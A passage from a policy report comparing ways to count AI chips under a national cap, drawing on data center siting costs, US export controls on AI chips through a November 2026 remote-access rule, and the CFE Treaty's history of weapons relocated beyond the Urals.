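Under owner counting, a company gains no allowance by building abroad, so it would choose a site for the same reasons as it does now. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled a 100-megawatt data center in each of ten countries, estimating its costs, taxes and revenue over twelve years. The UAE came first, about 3.5 percent ahead of the United States in second place. Germany came last, mainly because projects there take so long. The researchers call their conclusions tentative because much of the relevant information is private.

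The table lists how much value an American site would lose from various changes in the model. The last column gives the loss per H100-equivalent, based on the roughly 91,000 that 100 megawatts could run at 1.1 kilowatts each.

| Change | Loss for the site | Loss per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 18-month delay | $877 million | $9,600 |
| One-year delay | $543 million | $6,000 |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million | $4,900 |
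| State tax incentives end | $338 million | $3,700 |
| 20 percent tariff on servers, with buyers bearing 60 percent of it | $172 million | $1,900 |

The losses in the table are totals, while the $4,000 shadow price in the worked example is a yearly cost. Over four years, a home permit would cost $16,000, more than any loss in the table. Under host counting, a company might therefore accept Germany's slow grid to avoid paying for an American permit. Under owner counting, it would need a permit in either country, so it would bear the German delay without saving the cost of a permit.

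Owner counting would bring chips home only if the home country was a good place to build. In the model, the United States would overtake the UAE if its projects went nine months faster. If they were instead delayed by another year, it would fall to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, India and Canada. Faster permits and grid connections at home would therefore be more valuable to a government under owner counting than under host counting, where the country would already have as many chips as the cap allowed.

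Host counting would probably change companies' lobbying too. Just Security expected the Gulf deals to ease pressure on Washington to fix its permitting and energy problems, because companies that could build in the Gulf would spend less time demanding reform. Room for more chips in allied countries would have the same effect.

One remedy it suggests is to make the big cloud companies keep a large share of their chips in the United States. Under host counting, such a rule would reduce the number of chips they could have. In the example, the home country's companies have 10 million of their 13 million chips at home, or 77 percent. The cap would prevent them from adding any at home, so if the government required 80 percent, they could have only 12.5 million in total, half a million fewer than before.

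#### Security at home and abroad

Security arguments mostly favor building at home, but they apply more to some kinds of work than others. Brookings lists the theft of trained models, sabotage, foreign legal demands and military attack among the risks of building leading AI data centers overseas. It asks which work could go to which countries, and on what terms, but does not conclude that companies should keep everything in the United States. Training is the easiest work to send abroad and also the work governments would most want to protect.

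Under host counting, a government at its cap would have to choose which chips to keep at home. It could reserve its domestic capacity for secret training and let companies answer ordinary requests from data centers in allied countries. In *Global Compute and National Security*, Egan (2025) recommends something close to this for the United States even without a cap. She would keep the most advanced training in the United States and its closest allies, using Australia and the United Kingdom to relieve American bottlenecks, and offer less powerful computing to other partners. Under her proposal, the Gulf states could host secure data centers, with safeguards to keep those states from overtaking the United States.

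American regulators would also find it easier to protect data centers at home. According to Lawfare, a national security publication, they could set standards for buildings, staff and hardware there but have fewer tools overseas, where companies may share a building with tenants they know little about.

Data centers face a real risk of physical attack. Brookings reports that Iranian drone strikes on March 1, 2026, damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and the fire suppression systems then caused water damage. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteenfold, to $5 million for $100 million of coverage.

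They also modeled how a war would affect the UAE's position. With a six-month delay, somewhat higher building costs and moderate insurance premiums, the UAE fell from 3.5 percent ahead of the United States to 1.7 percent behind. A longer war left it 7.8 percent behind, in sixth place. That would be enough to bring many projects home under owner counting. Under host counting, a shadow price of $4,000 might still keep them in the Gulf, although companies could choose a safer ally if one had headroom.

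### Local opposition in the United States

American communities are making it harder to build data centers at home. Brookings reports that some counties have halted new data centers and that bills for statewide halts are advancing in some states with bipartisan support. Residents object to data centers' electricity and water use, the few jobs they create and their effect on local electricity prices. In November 2026, voters in several states approved measures to limit construction, according to *Trump announces plan to tax US companies that build data centers abroad* (Deutscher, 2026).

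Projects that meet opposition can often move to another state. Phillips-Robins and colleagues attribute much of America's speed in building data centers to developers' freedom to choose politically friendly states, often far from big cities, but they think this freedom is shrinking. Legislators have proposed bills to block new projects in Virginia, long a center of the industry, and in Georgia and Oklahoma, which had few restrictions.

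Opposition may eventually push some projects out of the United States. *If America Doesn't Want Data Centers, Where Will They Go?* (Barnes, 2026) suggests that big technology companies may look to Latin America. So far this is mostly a prediction, and announced plans still put most of the world's new AI capacity in the United States. Congress may also make building there easier. On November 19, 2026, the Senate approved a bill to speed up reviews of power plants and transmission lines, and the bill now goes to the House (Daly and Cooper, 2026, *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*).

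If opposition did become a hard limit, companies would put chips abroad under either counting rule. Suppose it kept the home country in the example from hosting more than 8 million chips. Under owner counting, companies could install 8 million at home and 2 million abroad, filling the cap of 10 million. Under host counting, the country couldn't use 2 million of the 10 million places under its cap. Home permits would be worth nothing, because companies would be short of sites rather than permits. Companies would still want another 5 million chips and could place 4.5 million of them with the allies.

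### Trump's proposed tax on building abroad

President Trump wants the opposite. On November 20, 2026, he said at a White House news conference that American companies building data centers in other countries would face "a tremendous tax." He gave no rate or starting date and did not say which companies would pay (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He also said he had not yet told his officials. As of early December, there was no sign of an order, a bill or a more detailed plan.

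His remarks left it unclear whether he meant a tax or a ban. He said companies could build abroad if they paid, but also that his administration would not allow a proposed data center in Finland. Google had recently committed 13 billion euros to computing infrastructure and related assets there, and Amazon had announced 18 billion euros of investment in Germany, partly for data centers. Deutscher points out that even a tax aimed only at AI would be hard to define, because cloud companies run AI and ordinary computing in the same buildings.

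In *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies That Build Them Outside*, Rainey (2026) reports that Trump argued China would otherwise "take all of them" and that he believes the most advanced AI must stay in American hands. Whether a tax on foreign sites would serve that aim depends on whether "American hands" refers to ownership or location. A Google data center in Finland, for example, is American-owned but on Finnish soil. The tax makes more sense if Trump fears that a host or an attacker could take the machines than if he mainly wants American companies to have as much computing power as possible.

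A cap would make the difference clear. The table shows how many million chips the home country's companies could have in the example, with and without a tax high enough to stop all building abroad. It assumes that these companies don't sell chips to foreign companies, rent chips from them, or build in non-member countries.

| Most chips that home sites can hold | Tax on building abroad | Total under host counting | Total under owner counting |
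|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | No | 13 | 10 |
| 10 or more | Yes | 10 | 10 |
| 8 | No | 12.5 | 10 |
| 8 | Yes | 8 | 8 |

Under host counting, the tax would leave the home country's companies with 3 million fewer chips, or 4.5 million fewer if local opposition also limited building at home. Under owner counting, the tax would not reduce their total as long as home sites could hold the full 10 million. If opposition limited home sites to 8 million, the tax would leave a fifth of the national cap unused.

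Under host counting, a tax of more than $2,500 a year per chip would be enough to remove the gain in the worked example. A government that joined a host-counting agreement would therefore have a strong reason to exempt allied countries. Under owner counting, a government would lose little by keeping the tax if it could persuade its own communities to accept the data centers. Trump has urged communities to accept them and to make the developers pay.

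## What US chip export controls show about each test

Since 2022 the United States has applied versions of all three tests to AI chips, though to keep the chips from China rather than to count them. Officials first looked at the chips' destination country, then at the buyer's nationality, and since November 2026 at the nationality of the customer who uses the computing power. Each new test covered something the existing ones had missed.

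| Test | In force since | Fact that decides | Closest counting rule | What stayed outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | October 2022 | Country receiving the chips | Host counting | Data centers that Chinese companies owned in other countries |
| Headquarters | November 2023 | Home of the buyer or its ultimate parent | Owner counting | Chips that Chinese companies rented from foreign owners |
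| User | November 2026 | Home of the customer or its ultimate parent | User test | Small, separate sites, and probably data centers inside the United States |

The newer tests did not replace the older ones, so a single sale can now need a license for more than one reason.

### Limits by destination

The United States released its first broad limits on advanced AI chips on October 7, 2022, according to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls. The limits applied to all of China, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. A seller needed a license to ship the chips to Shanghai, but a Chinese company could still have them delivered to a data center in Singapore or Johor.

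American officials worried that Chinese institutions were buying chips for foreign sites through shell companies, or renting chips from foreign cloud companies, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025). It is unclear how many chips Chinese companies bought for foreign sites in this period. They had only thirteen months before the next rule, and many large data centers take longer than that to build. The episode therefore gives little idea of how much companies would relocate under host counting, even though they had an obvious way to do it.

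### Following the parent company

On November 17, 2023, the United States began requiring a license for chip sales to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement applies wherever the company's data center is. A Chinese company could no longer get around the controls by setting up a Singaporean subsidiary. Unlike the suspended 50 percent rule, this test doesn't require officials to list any company by name.

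Officials also extended the destination test to several countries outside China, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The UAE's AI company G42 got chips only after months of negotiation. The Carnegie Endowment reports that G42 sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and formed a partnership with Microsoft. A licensing officer can demand such changes case by case. Under a cap that counts chips by host country, G42's chips would count toward the UAE's total regardless of what other equipment the company used alongside them.

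The headquarters test later became uncertain by accident. In January 2025 the Biden administration moved it, for the most advanced chips, into a new worldwide licensing requirement. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce that requirement. Companies then asked whether the older test still applied to Chinese-owned businesses in countries where no license had been needed before. On May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it did. Legitimate data center operators could keep using chips they already had until further notice. A chip agreement could avoid similar confusion by defining nationality in a separate article, so that governments could drop another provision without putting the definition in doubt.

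For some chips, the United States later gave Chinese buyers a better chance of a license in China than abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case review of sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, an improved H100. Officials would still presume denial for sales of these chips to Chinese companies in other countries, such as Malaysia.

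### Chips that Chinese companies rented

The headquarters test applied to whoever received the chips. If an Indonesian company bought them and rented them to a Chinese company, both the destination and the buyer were Indonesian, so neither test covered the sale. The bureau had also ruled out treating the rental as an export. In January 2009 it advised that providing computing power over the cloud fell outside its regulations, and it repeated this view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

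Tencent's rental was much larger than INF Tech's. INF Tech used 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia to train AI systems for finance and science. If these were B200s, they had the computing power of about 5,200 H100s. Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan equal about 34,000 H100s. MEXC's *Tencent uses Datasection’s Osaka and Sydney data centers* (2025) identifies the Japanese provider as Datasection, a former marketing software company that had moved into AI the year before. In its account, which differs slightly from the usual one, Tencent's contracts went through a third party and covered a large part of the 15,000 chips, but not clearly all of them.

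Some early customers carried their data to chips abroad by hand instead of sending it over a network. Huxiu's *中国AI大迁徙* (2026) describes four Chinese engineers who flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur in March 2025 with 60 hard drives in their suitcases. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center. Later customers mostly worked remotely.

Huxiu, a Chinese business publication, estimates that Chinese companies could use about a million H100-equivalents abroad by late 2026, three quarters of them in Southeast Asia. That is more than the roughly 855,000 that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, although the two figures are about a year apart and some of the chips abroad may be counted in both.

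At the same time, loans to data center companies in the Asia-Pacific region grew from almost nothing in 2023 to more than $49 billion, according to Bloomberg data cited in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026). American cloud companies were also expanding in the region, so the controls explain only part of the growth. But Chinese demand was important to some of the largest sites. In early 2025, CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* cited a projection that ByteDance would lease 628 megawatts in Malaysia by 2027, enough for about 570,000 H100-equivalents at 1.1 kilowatts each.

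Export controls barred sales of the best Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, so renting was their only lawful way to use them. Under owner counting with tradable permits, a company could still buy the chips and pay $4,000 a year for each permit, as in the worked example, and some would prefer that to renting.

Chinese companies could also rent chips inside the United States. Sales to a data center in Texas are not exports, even if a foreign company owns it, so the bureau had few ways to control who used the chips there. Tan thinks Chinese companies preferred other countries because the US government can more easily gather intelligence on computers within its own borders. The Remote Access Security Act would bring remote use under export controls. The House of Representatives passed the 2024 version, but it stalled in the Senate. The House had passed a revised version by May 2026.

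### The November 2026 rule

The Trump administration issued a rule without waiting for Congress. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around limits on shipping chips.

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security rule, took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a license to export advanced AI chips, or to pass them on abroad, if the seller knows they are for a data center that will provide "significant" computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Officials decide each application on its merits. The rule is thus a user test that identifies the user's country in the same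 way as the 2023 test identified the buyer's.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is:

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

About 330 B200s would reach the threshold. INF Tech's rental was roughly seven times the threshold, and Tencent's was about 45 times. The earlier Johor example, in which a Chinese developer rents 100,000 H100s, is 132 times the threshold.

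#### Splitting a rental between sites

A customer might try to stay under the threshold by renting a few hundred chips at each of many sites. To prevent this, officials add up the computing power in "linked data centers," which Morrison Foerster describes as sites whose networks let them share resources, balance work and copy data as a single whole. A Chinese customer could rent 15,000 H100s across twenty separate sites, with 750 at each. If the customer used all twenty for one training run, the sites would probably count as linked, and their total computing power would be about twenty times the threshold.

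Answering users' requests is easier to split across sites, because each site can run its own copy of a model. Even so, Tencent would have needed at least 45 unconnected sites to spread the computing power of 15,000 B200s. INF Tech would have needed seven, which seems manageable for a small company with a patient supplier. Tan points out that customers can also use shell companies to hide their owners and virtual private networks to hide their location.

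The rule also covers a data center that changes customers. If a Malaysian company buys chips for a local bank and later rents them to a Chinese developer, it then needs a license, even if it had no part in the original export. Faisal reports that officials will presume a seller knew of a forbidden use if the data center would not or could not disclose its owners.

#### Existing customers and exempt uses

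Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies had 90 days, until about February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. If they continue without one, they risk losing access to future American chips. That threat matters most to a growing company. An operator with a full building and no plans to expand would have less to lose by keeping its Chinese customer until the chips wore out.

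Commercial recommender systems, which choose what a shopper or social media user sees next, do not need a license. ByteDance could therefore use many chips abroad to recommend TikTok videos but would need a license to train a large chatbot on them. Because the same chips can often do both kinds of work, the data center operator or its regulator would need a way to tell which kind they were doing, perhaps from how the machines communicate or how long a computation runs.

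The rule does not seem to affect rentals inside the United States, since it applies to exports and transfers abroad. Before the rule came out, Tan warned that controlling only foreign data centers would encourage Chinese companies to rent from American ones. If they did, the user test would have moved their computing to the United States, where the government can watch it more easily.

#### Licenses for five countries

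A separate part of the rule requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. Officials consider these countries more likely to let chips be diverted. Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need this license if the seller reports the shipment.

Suppose Microsoft and a Malaysian cloud company plan identical data centers in Johor, both for Australian customers. Only the Malaysian company needs a license, so the rule favors American owners in the five countries. The Malaysian company could avoid the license by building in Japan, which is not on the list, but it would still need one there to serve a large Chinese customer.

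Host governments have a reason to cooperate with these controls even if they dislike them. The bureau lists possible penalties for countries that tolerate evasion, including restrictions on their exports to the United States, stricter chip licensing and a lower status in the export control system. Singapore and Malaysia depend on American trade, so the threat is serious. Members of a chip agreement could make a similar threat only against countries that needed something from them.

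### Early signs of a move back to China

In the two weeks after the rule took effect, most of the reported plans were to shift spending toward China. Tencent was considering moving up to half of its budget for Nvidia chips and rentals to Chinese suppliers, according to *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance to shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan, or about $4.4 billion, on Nvidia chips in 2027. At the rough prices given earlier, half of that would buy 90,000 H100-equivalents or rent about 150,000 for a year. Alibaba and ByteDance were making similar changes. None of the three had decided how much to move, because they did not yet know how strictly Washington would enforce the rule.

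Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer, reportedly gave up a $150 million lease on Nvidia chips in Indonesia. Huxiu describes inland data center hubs in China that have already installed Huawei's Ascend chips. One of them, Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, has 800 megawatts planned, and the first 120 megawatts took a year to deliver. Chinese companies could reportedly use the equivalent of 750,000 H100s in Southeast Asia, which would need about 825 megawatts. China can therefore probably supply enough electricity, although its own chips need more of it for the same work.

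Chips will be harder for Chinese companies to get. Reuters' sources said Chinese production could not keep up with demand. The rule also made it harder for Chinese chip designers to use factories abroad, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC suspended some of their advanced orders. Three sources expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, had already fallen behind schedule on its next main model. Some of the computing that leaves Southeast Asia may therefore not reappear anywhere for several years.

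In September, Alibaba announced its first cloud data centers in Turkey, Finland and the Netherlands and a worldwide target of more than 20 gigawatts by 2032, according to *Chinese cloud providers race to meet surging global AI demand* (Ma, 2026). On November 19, its chief executive said it might lower the target. The company also warned that the rule could affect some of its expansion abroad, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026).

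Lenders reacted before most customers did. Faisal, summarizing Bloomberg's reporting, describes delays, extra reviews or missing lenders for four loans worth $7.8 billion. The largest, at $6.6 billion, is for Bridge Data Centres, which serves ByteDance in Malaysia. Another is for Aolani, which also does business with ByteDance. Two American banks added a clause to the Bridge loan that could let lenders declare a default if the borrower broke the export rules. Nobody had reported a canceled deal by late November, but bankers in Singapore expected such loans in the region to be delayed by six to twelve months.

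A user test in a chip agreement could affect construction in the same way. A bank financing a building for ten years wants to know whether the tenant will still be allowed to use it. If the agreement counted chips by user, lending to a data center with one large customer from a country at its cap would be riskier than lending to one with many small customers from countries below their caps. Lenders might then favor sites that could easily find new tenants, even before inspections began.

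Two weeks of plans and delayed loans are still weak evidence. The US government could grant many licenses, since officials will decide case by case, and Chinese companies have a reason to say they can manage without Nvidia.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The worldwide licensing requirement that caused the confusion over the headquarters test was part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The Biden administration published it in January 2025. The Trump administration never enforced it and formally rescinded it in the rule of November 2026. It tried to control where AI chips were located by limiting the share in particular places, and it remains the most detailed American plan for doing so.

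The rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies, such as the United Kingdom, Japan and Australia, could import advanced chips almost freely. China, Russia and other adversaries could import almost none. Most of the world was in between, including India, Malaysia, the UAE and nearly two dozen members of NATO.

A large US cloud company could apply for a single approval to build in the middle group of countries. In return, it had to keep at least 50 percent of its AI computing power in the United States, no more than 25 percent outside the United States and the close allies, and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-group country. The table applies these limits to a US company with one million identical chips.

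| Location | Share allowed | Number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| United States | At least 50% | At least 500,000 |
| All middle-group countries together | At most 25% | At most 250,000 |
| Any one middle-group country | At most 7% | At most 70,000 |

The company would have to use at least four middle-group countries to place all 250,000 chips there. It could put another 250,000 in allied countries or keep them at home.

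#### What one more foreign chip would require

Suppose the company already has 70,000 chips in Malaysia and wants one more. If n is the number of chips in Malaysia and N is the company's total, the rule requires:

n / N ≤ 0.07, so N ≥ n / 0.07

Each additional chip in Malaysia raises the company's minimum total by 1 / 0.07, or about 14.3 chips, including the Malaysian one. If the company has only just met the 50 percent requirement, about 7.1 of those 14.3 chips must be in the United States. To add 10,000 chips in Malaysia, it would have to add about 143,000 in total, with at least 71,000 in the United States.

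A company that already planned to add 13.3 chips elsewhere for each one in Malaysia would lose nothing. If its fleet grew from 1 million to 2.5 million chips in a year, its limit in Malaysia would automatically rise from 70,000 to 175,000. A company with no other plans to expand would face a high cost. If each of the 13.3 chips elsewhere lost $100 a year, the chip in Malaysia would have to make a profit of $1,330 a year to offset the loss.

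The shares also favored large companies. To place 50,000 chips in one middle-group country, a company would need at least 714,000 in total, while a company with 200,000 could place only 14,000 there. Oracle had relied heavily on Malaysia, where it planned to invest $6.5 billion, and CSIS expected the company to exceed the 7 percent limit. Oracle could have met the limit by building much more in the United States and allied countries. The Carnegie Endowment reports that it instead lobbied hard against the rule, calling it "by far history’s worst government technology idea."

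The rule might have had little effect on most companies at first. CSIS cites industry data showing that the United States already had more than half of the world's AI data center capacity, and that together with the close allies it had more than three quarters. The Carnegie Endowment expected the rule to encourage more building in the United States, which was reasonable, but the government abandoned the rule before anyone could test that prediction. The shares would have let companies earn the right to build abroad by building at home, whereas Trump's proposed tax would charge them for building abroad.

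A national cap with host counting would reverse that incentive. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, 100 additional chips in Texas let the company place up to seven more in Malaysia. The rule's shares did not limit how many chips a company, or the world, could have in total. Under host counting, those 100 chips would all count against the American cap and would not let the company place any more abroad.

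#### Limits on whole countries

The AI Diffusion Rule included something close to national caps. Each middle-group country could import about 49,900 H100-equivalents through 2027, not counting small orders of up to about 1,700. The DayOne campus in Johor now has nearly twelve times a country's allocation, which suggests the rule could have severely slowed Malaysia's growth if it had applied to everyone.

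Trusted companies from middle-group countries could apply for a separate allowance, rising to about 320,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, and their chips did not count toward the country's limit. The total number of chips in a country could therefore be several times that limit. American officials cared more about which companies controlled the chips, and under what security conditions, than about the total in each country.

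CSIS argues that the limits would have tightened as chips improved, because 50,000 H100s have the same computing power as about 22,000 B200s or 13,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300s. Counting in TPP reduces the number of newer chips a country can have, but the computing power allowed stays the same. A fixed limit would still have left these countries further behind each year, because computing power in the rest of the world was growing so fast. An agreement that froze national caps would limit every member, so a capped country would fall behind only the countries outside the agreement.

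Governments in the middle group had not agreed to their limits, and several had planned large AI industries. CSIS expected some to try to avoid depending on either the United States or China. According to Morrison Foerster, the Trump administration dropped the rule four months after its publication, amid protests from industry and partner countries.

### How export denial differs from an agreed cap

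American export controls limit what other countries can buy from the United States and its partners, but not how many chips American companies have or how many China makes for itself. When Tencent replaces a rented Nvidia chip with one from Huawei in Inner Mongolia, it escapes the controls. This return to Chinese hardware is the strongest response to the 2026 rule so far, but it would not get around an agreed cap that China had joined, because the Huawei chip would count for China under owner counting, host counting or a user test.

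Chinese companies also had a different reason to go abroad than companies would have if their country had reached its chip cap. They wanted hardware they could not lawfully obtain at home, so the amount they rented depended on how much better Nvidia's chips were than Chinese ones. A cap could push companies abroad even if every country had equally good chips, so the rental figures cannot be converted into a leakage rate for either counting rule.

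In export controls, tests can overlap without causing a problem. A Chinese-owned data center in Malaysia with a Chinese customer might need a license under all three. But an agreement has to count each chip only once, so negotiators who combined the tests would have to decide which takes priority.

China has no duty to help enforce American controls. Its Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the day after officials filed the 2026 rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Under an agreement, China would have promised to report the chips its companies use abroad in return for similar American reports. Either government might still be slow to investigate one of its own companies if that company's hidden rentals gave the country an advantage.

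The United States can make foreign data center operators answer questions about their customers because the operators want the next generation of US chips. Members of an agreement would have the same power over non-members only while they controlled the chip supply. If a non-member could buy Chinese chips instead, or if China joined the agreement but its manufacturers kept selling abroad, data center operators in non-member countries could refuse to name their tenants and still expand.

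## What happened when arms treaties counted weapons by place

Arms treaties are a closer parallel to a national cap on chips than export controls are, because governments that sign an arms treaty accept limits on their own holdings. The most useful case is the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (the CFE Treaty), which 22 states from NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed on November 19, 1990. It limited tanks, armored combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains in Russia. The Soviet army's tanks counted toward the limits only if they were west of the Urals.

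### Moving weapons beyond the Urals

Soviet holdings inside the treaty's area fell by more than half in the two years before the signing. The table uses Soviet figures from a history of the treaty on the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) website.

| | July 1988 | November 1990 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 41,580 | 20,694 | 20,886 |
| Armored combat vehicles | 57,800 | 29,348 | 28,452 |
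| Artillery | 42,400 | 13,828 | 28,572 |
| Total | 141,780 | 63,870 | 77,910 |

Relocation explains most of the fall. According to FAS's *Reduction Years*, the Soviet Union moved more than 57,000 pieces of equipment out of the area before the signing. It destroyed, exported or converted others, including more than 4,000 tanks. It did not have to declare its weapons beyond the Urals, show them to inspectors or destroy any of them.

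The treaty's formula for reductions made the date of a move important. In the text at FAS, a state had to remove at least the difference between its holdings and its national limit, using its holdings at signing or when the treaty took effect, whichever were larger. The Soviet limit for tanks was 13,150. With the tanks it had in the area in 1988, the Soviet Union would have had to remove:

41,580 − 13,150 = 28,430 tanks

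With the tanks that remained at the signing, the number was:

20,694 − 13,150 = 7,544 tanks

Only tanks that left before November 19 reduced this number. This created an incentive to have few weapons in the area on the baseline date, whereas a chip cap based on past capacity would reward adding more before its baseline date.

The treaty was only one reason for the moves. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *The CFE Treaty* (1991) attributes them partly to cuts that the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had already promised and partly to agreements to withdraw from Hungary, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Germany. It adds that the Soviet military wanted to avoid destroying its equipment. The 57,000 pieces moved, about 40 percent of the 1988 total, are therefore the most that the treaty could have caused the Soviet Union to relocate.

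The moves still had a large effect on the treaty's results. In 1990, American officials had told the committee to expect the Soviet Union to destroy some 100,000 pieces. By late 1991, the committee estimated about 23,000. It thought the only practical way to prevent the moves would have been to finish the negotiations sooner.

Moving equipment also reduced the number of inspections. According to FAS, Soviet diplomats said that many specialized units no longer held any weapons that the treaty limited, so the number of Soviet units and sites open to routine inspection fell from about 1,500 to fewer than 1,000. The number of inspections each state had to accept depended on that count. FAS's *Inspections and Verification* gives a quota of 20 percent for the first 120 days, so the Soviet Union would have had to accept fewer than 200 inspections instead of about 300.

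Other governments could not immediately tell whether the Soviet Union had moved its weapons or hidden them. US officials first thought the Soviet figures might leave out 20,000 to 40,000 items. By January 1991, American intelligence had lowered the estimate to between 2,000 and 3,000. If an agreement counted chips only in some places, a sudden fall in a member's total could raise the same suspicion, and chips are much easier to hide than tanks.

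### Reassigning army divisions to the navy

The Soviet Union also tried to exempt weapons that stayed in Europe. Its high command had transferred three army divisions to naval forces and created new coastal defense units. Together, the naval infantry and coastal defense forces held 933 tanks, 1,725 armored combat vehicles and 1,080 pieces of artillery, or 3,738 weapons in all. Soviet diplomats argued that these weapons did not count because the treaty did not cover naval forces.

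The Soviet Union had some basis for its argument, since the mandate for the negotiations excluded naval forces. But the treaty's counting rule covered all tanks, armored vehicles and artillery in the area, apart from listed exceptions such as museum pieces and weapons awaiting export. The list had no exception for weapons that belonged to a navy. All 21 other signatories rejected the Soviet reading, including the Soviet Union's Warsaw Pact allies.

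The dispute delayed the treaty for months. In December 1990 the American negotiator, James Woolsey, told the Soviet defense minister that the United States would accept his position "over my dead body." On February 14, 1991, Secretary of State James Baker announced that the president would not send the treaty to the Senate for approval. The United States could hold out because the treaty had not yet taken effect.

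### The 1991 settlement

The two sides settled both disputes on June 14, 1991. The naval units kept their weapons, but the Soviet Union agreed to remove an equal number of other weapons from the area, beyond the cuts it already had to make. FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, a US government document, explains that neither side had to give up its reading of the treaty. The Soviet Union could meet part of its promise by replacing the seats on one side of 753 armored vehicles with ammunition racks, so that the vehicles carried fewer soldiers and no longer counted.

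The equipment beyond the Urals received looser treatment, as the table shows.

| | Moved beyond the Urals | Reassigned to naval forces |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Location | Holder |
| Pieces involved | More than 57,000 | 3,738 |
| Pieces the Soviet Union promised to destroy, convert or alter | At least 14,500 | 3,738 |
| Type of promise | Political | Legally binding |
| Checks on the reductions | Satellites only | On-site inspection west of the Urals, satellites to the east |

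The Soviet Union therefore offset every weapon it had reassigned to naval forces, but promised to eliminate only about a quarter of those it had moved east of the Urals. It also said it would not store the rest in a way that allowed a rapid return. Some governments called the moves a circumvention of the treaty, but its limits did not apply east of the Urals. Those governments could then only withdraw from the treaty if the Soviet Union built up enough forces there to threaten the balance in Europe.

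The settlement also prevented later reassignments from removing equipment from the count. All land-based equipment in the area would count "irrespective of assignment" unless the agreed documents made an exception. One exception left out 1,701 armored personnel carriers used to guard nuclear missile forces, but the Soviet Union could not increase their number.

Under owner counting, the ultimate-parent test would do the same for a company's subsidiaries. The naval dispute is less useful for understanding sales to independent foreign companies, because the Soviet army and navy belonged to the same state, so nobody had to decide which country the tanks belonged to.

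That question arose six months later, when the Soviet Union collapsed. Eight successor states inside the treaty's area divided the Soviet weapons and limits among themselves in May 1992, but the reductions they declared that December fell 1,789 tanks short of the original Soviet obligation. Much of the shortfall was in the Caucasus, where armed groups controlled some equipment and departing Russian troops had left some behind as scrap. Everyone knew roughly where these weapons were, but no government would count them as its own.

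### Limits for groups of states

The 1990 treaty allowed NATO and the Warsaw Pact 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armored combat vehicles and 20,000 pieces of artillery each in the area. No single state could have more than about a third of the two groups' combined total. Each group divided its limit among its members. Once a group had allocated its whole limit, a member could raise its share only if another member of the group lowered its own.

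An American tank in West Germany counted toward the US share and NATO's total. It also counted toward NATO's limits for nested zones, which kept forces from concentrating in the center of Europe. In the innermost zone, which included Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia, each group could have at most 7,500 tanks in active units. NATO could make room there by moving American tanks to Britain, but they would still count toward the US share. Germany had no separate limit on the total number of weapons on its soil.

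NATO members used the division into national shares to their advantage. The Senate committee expected that the United States would not have to destroy any equipment if it gave weapons to its allies as planned. The United States had 5,904 tanks in the area at the signing, so these transfers could spare a good deal of equipment from destruction, but they could not raise NATO's total. If the United States lowered the number of weapons it had to remove, its allies had to fit the extra weapons within their own limits or accept larger reductions. A transfer of chips between two members of an agreement would work in much the same way if both were already at their caps.

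### Separate ceilings for ownership and territory

Limits for two alliances made little sense after the Warsaw Pact dissolved and some of its former members prepared to join NATO. In November 1999, thirty states signed the *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* at a summit hosted by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). The agreement replaced the group limits and zones with two kinds of ceiling.

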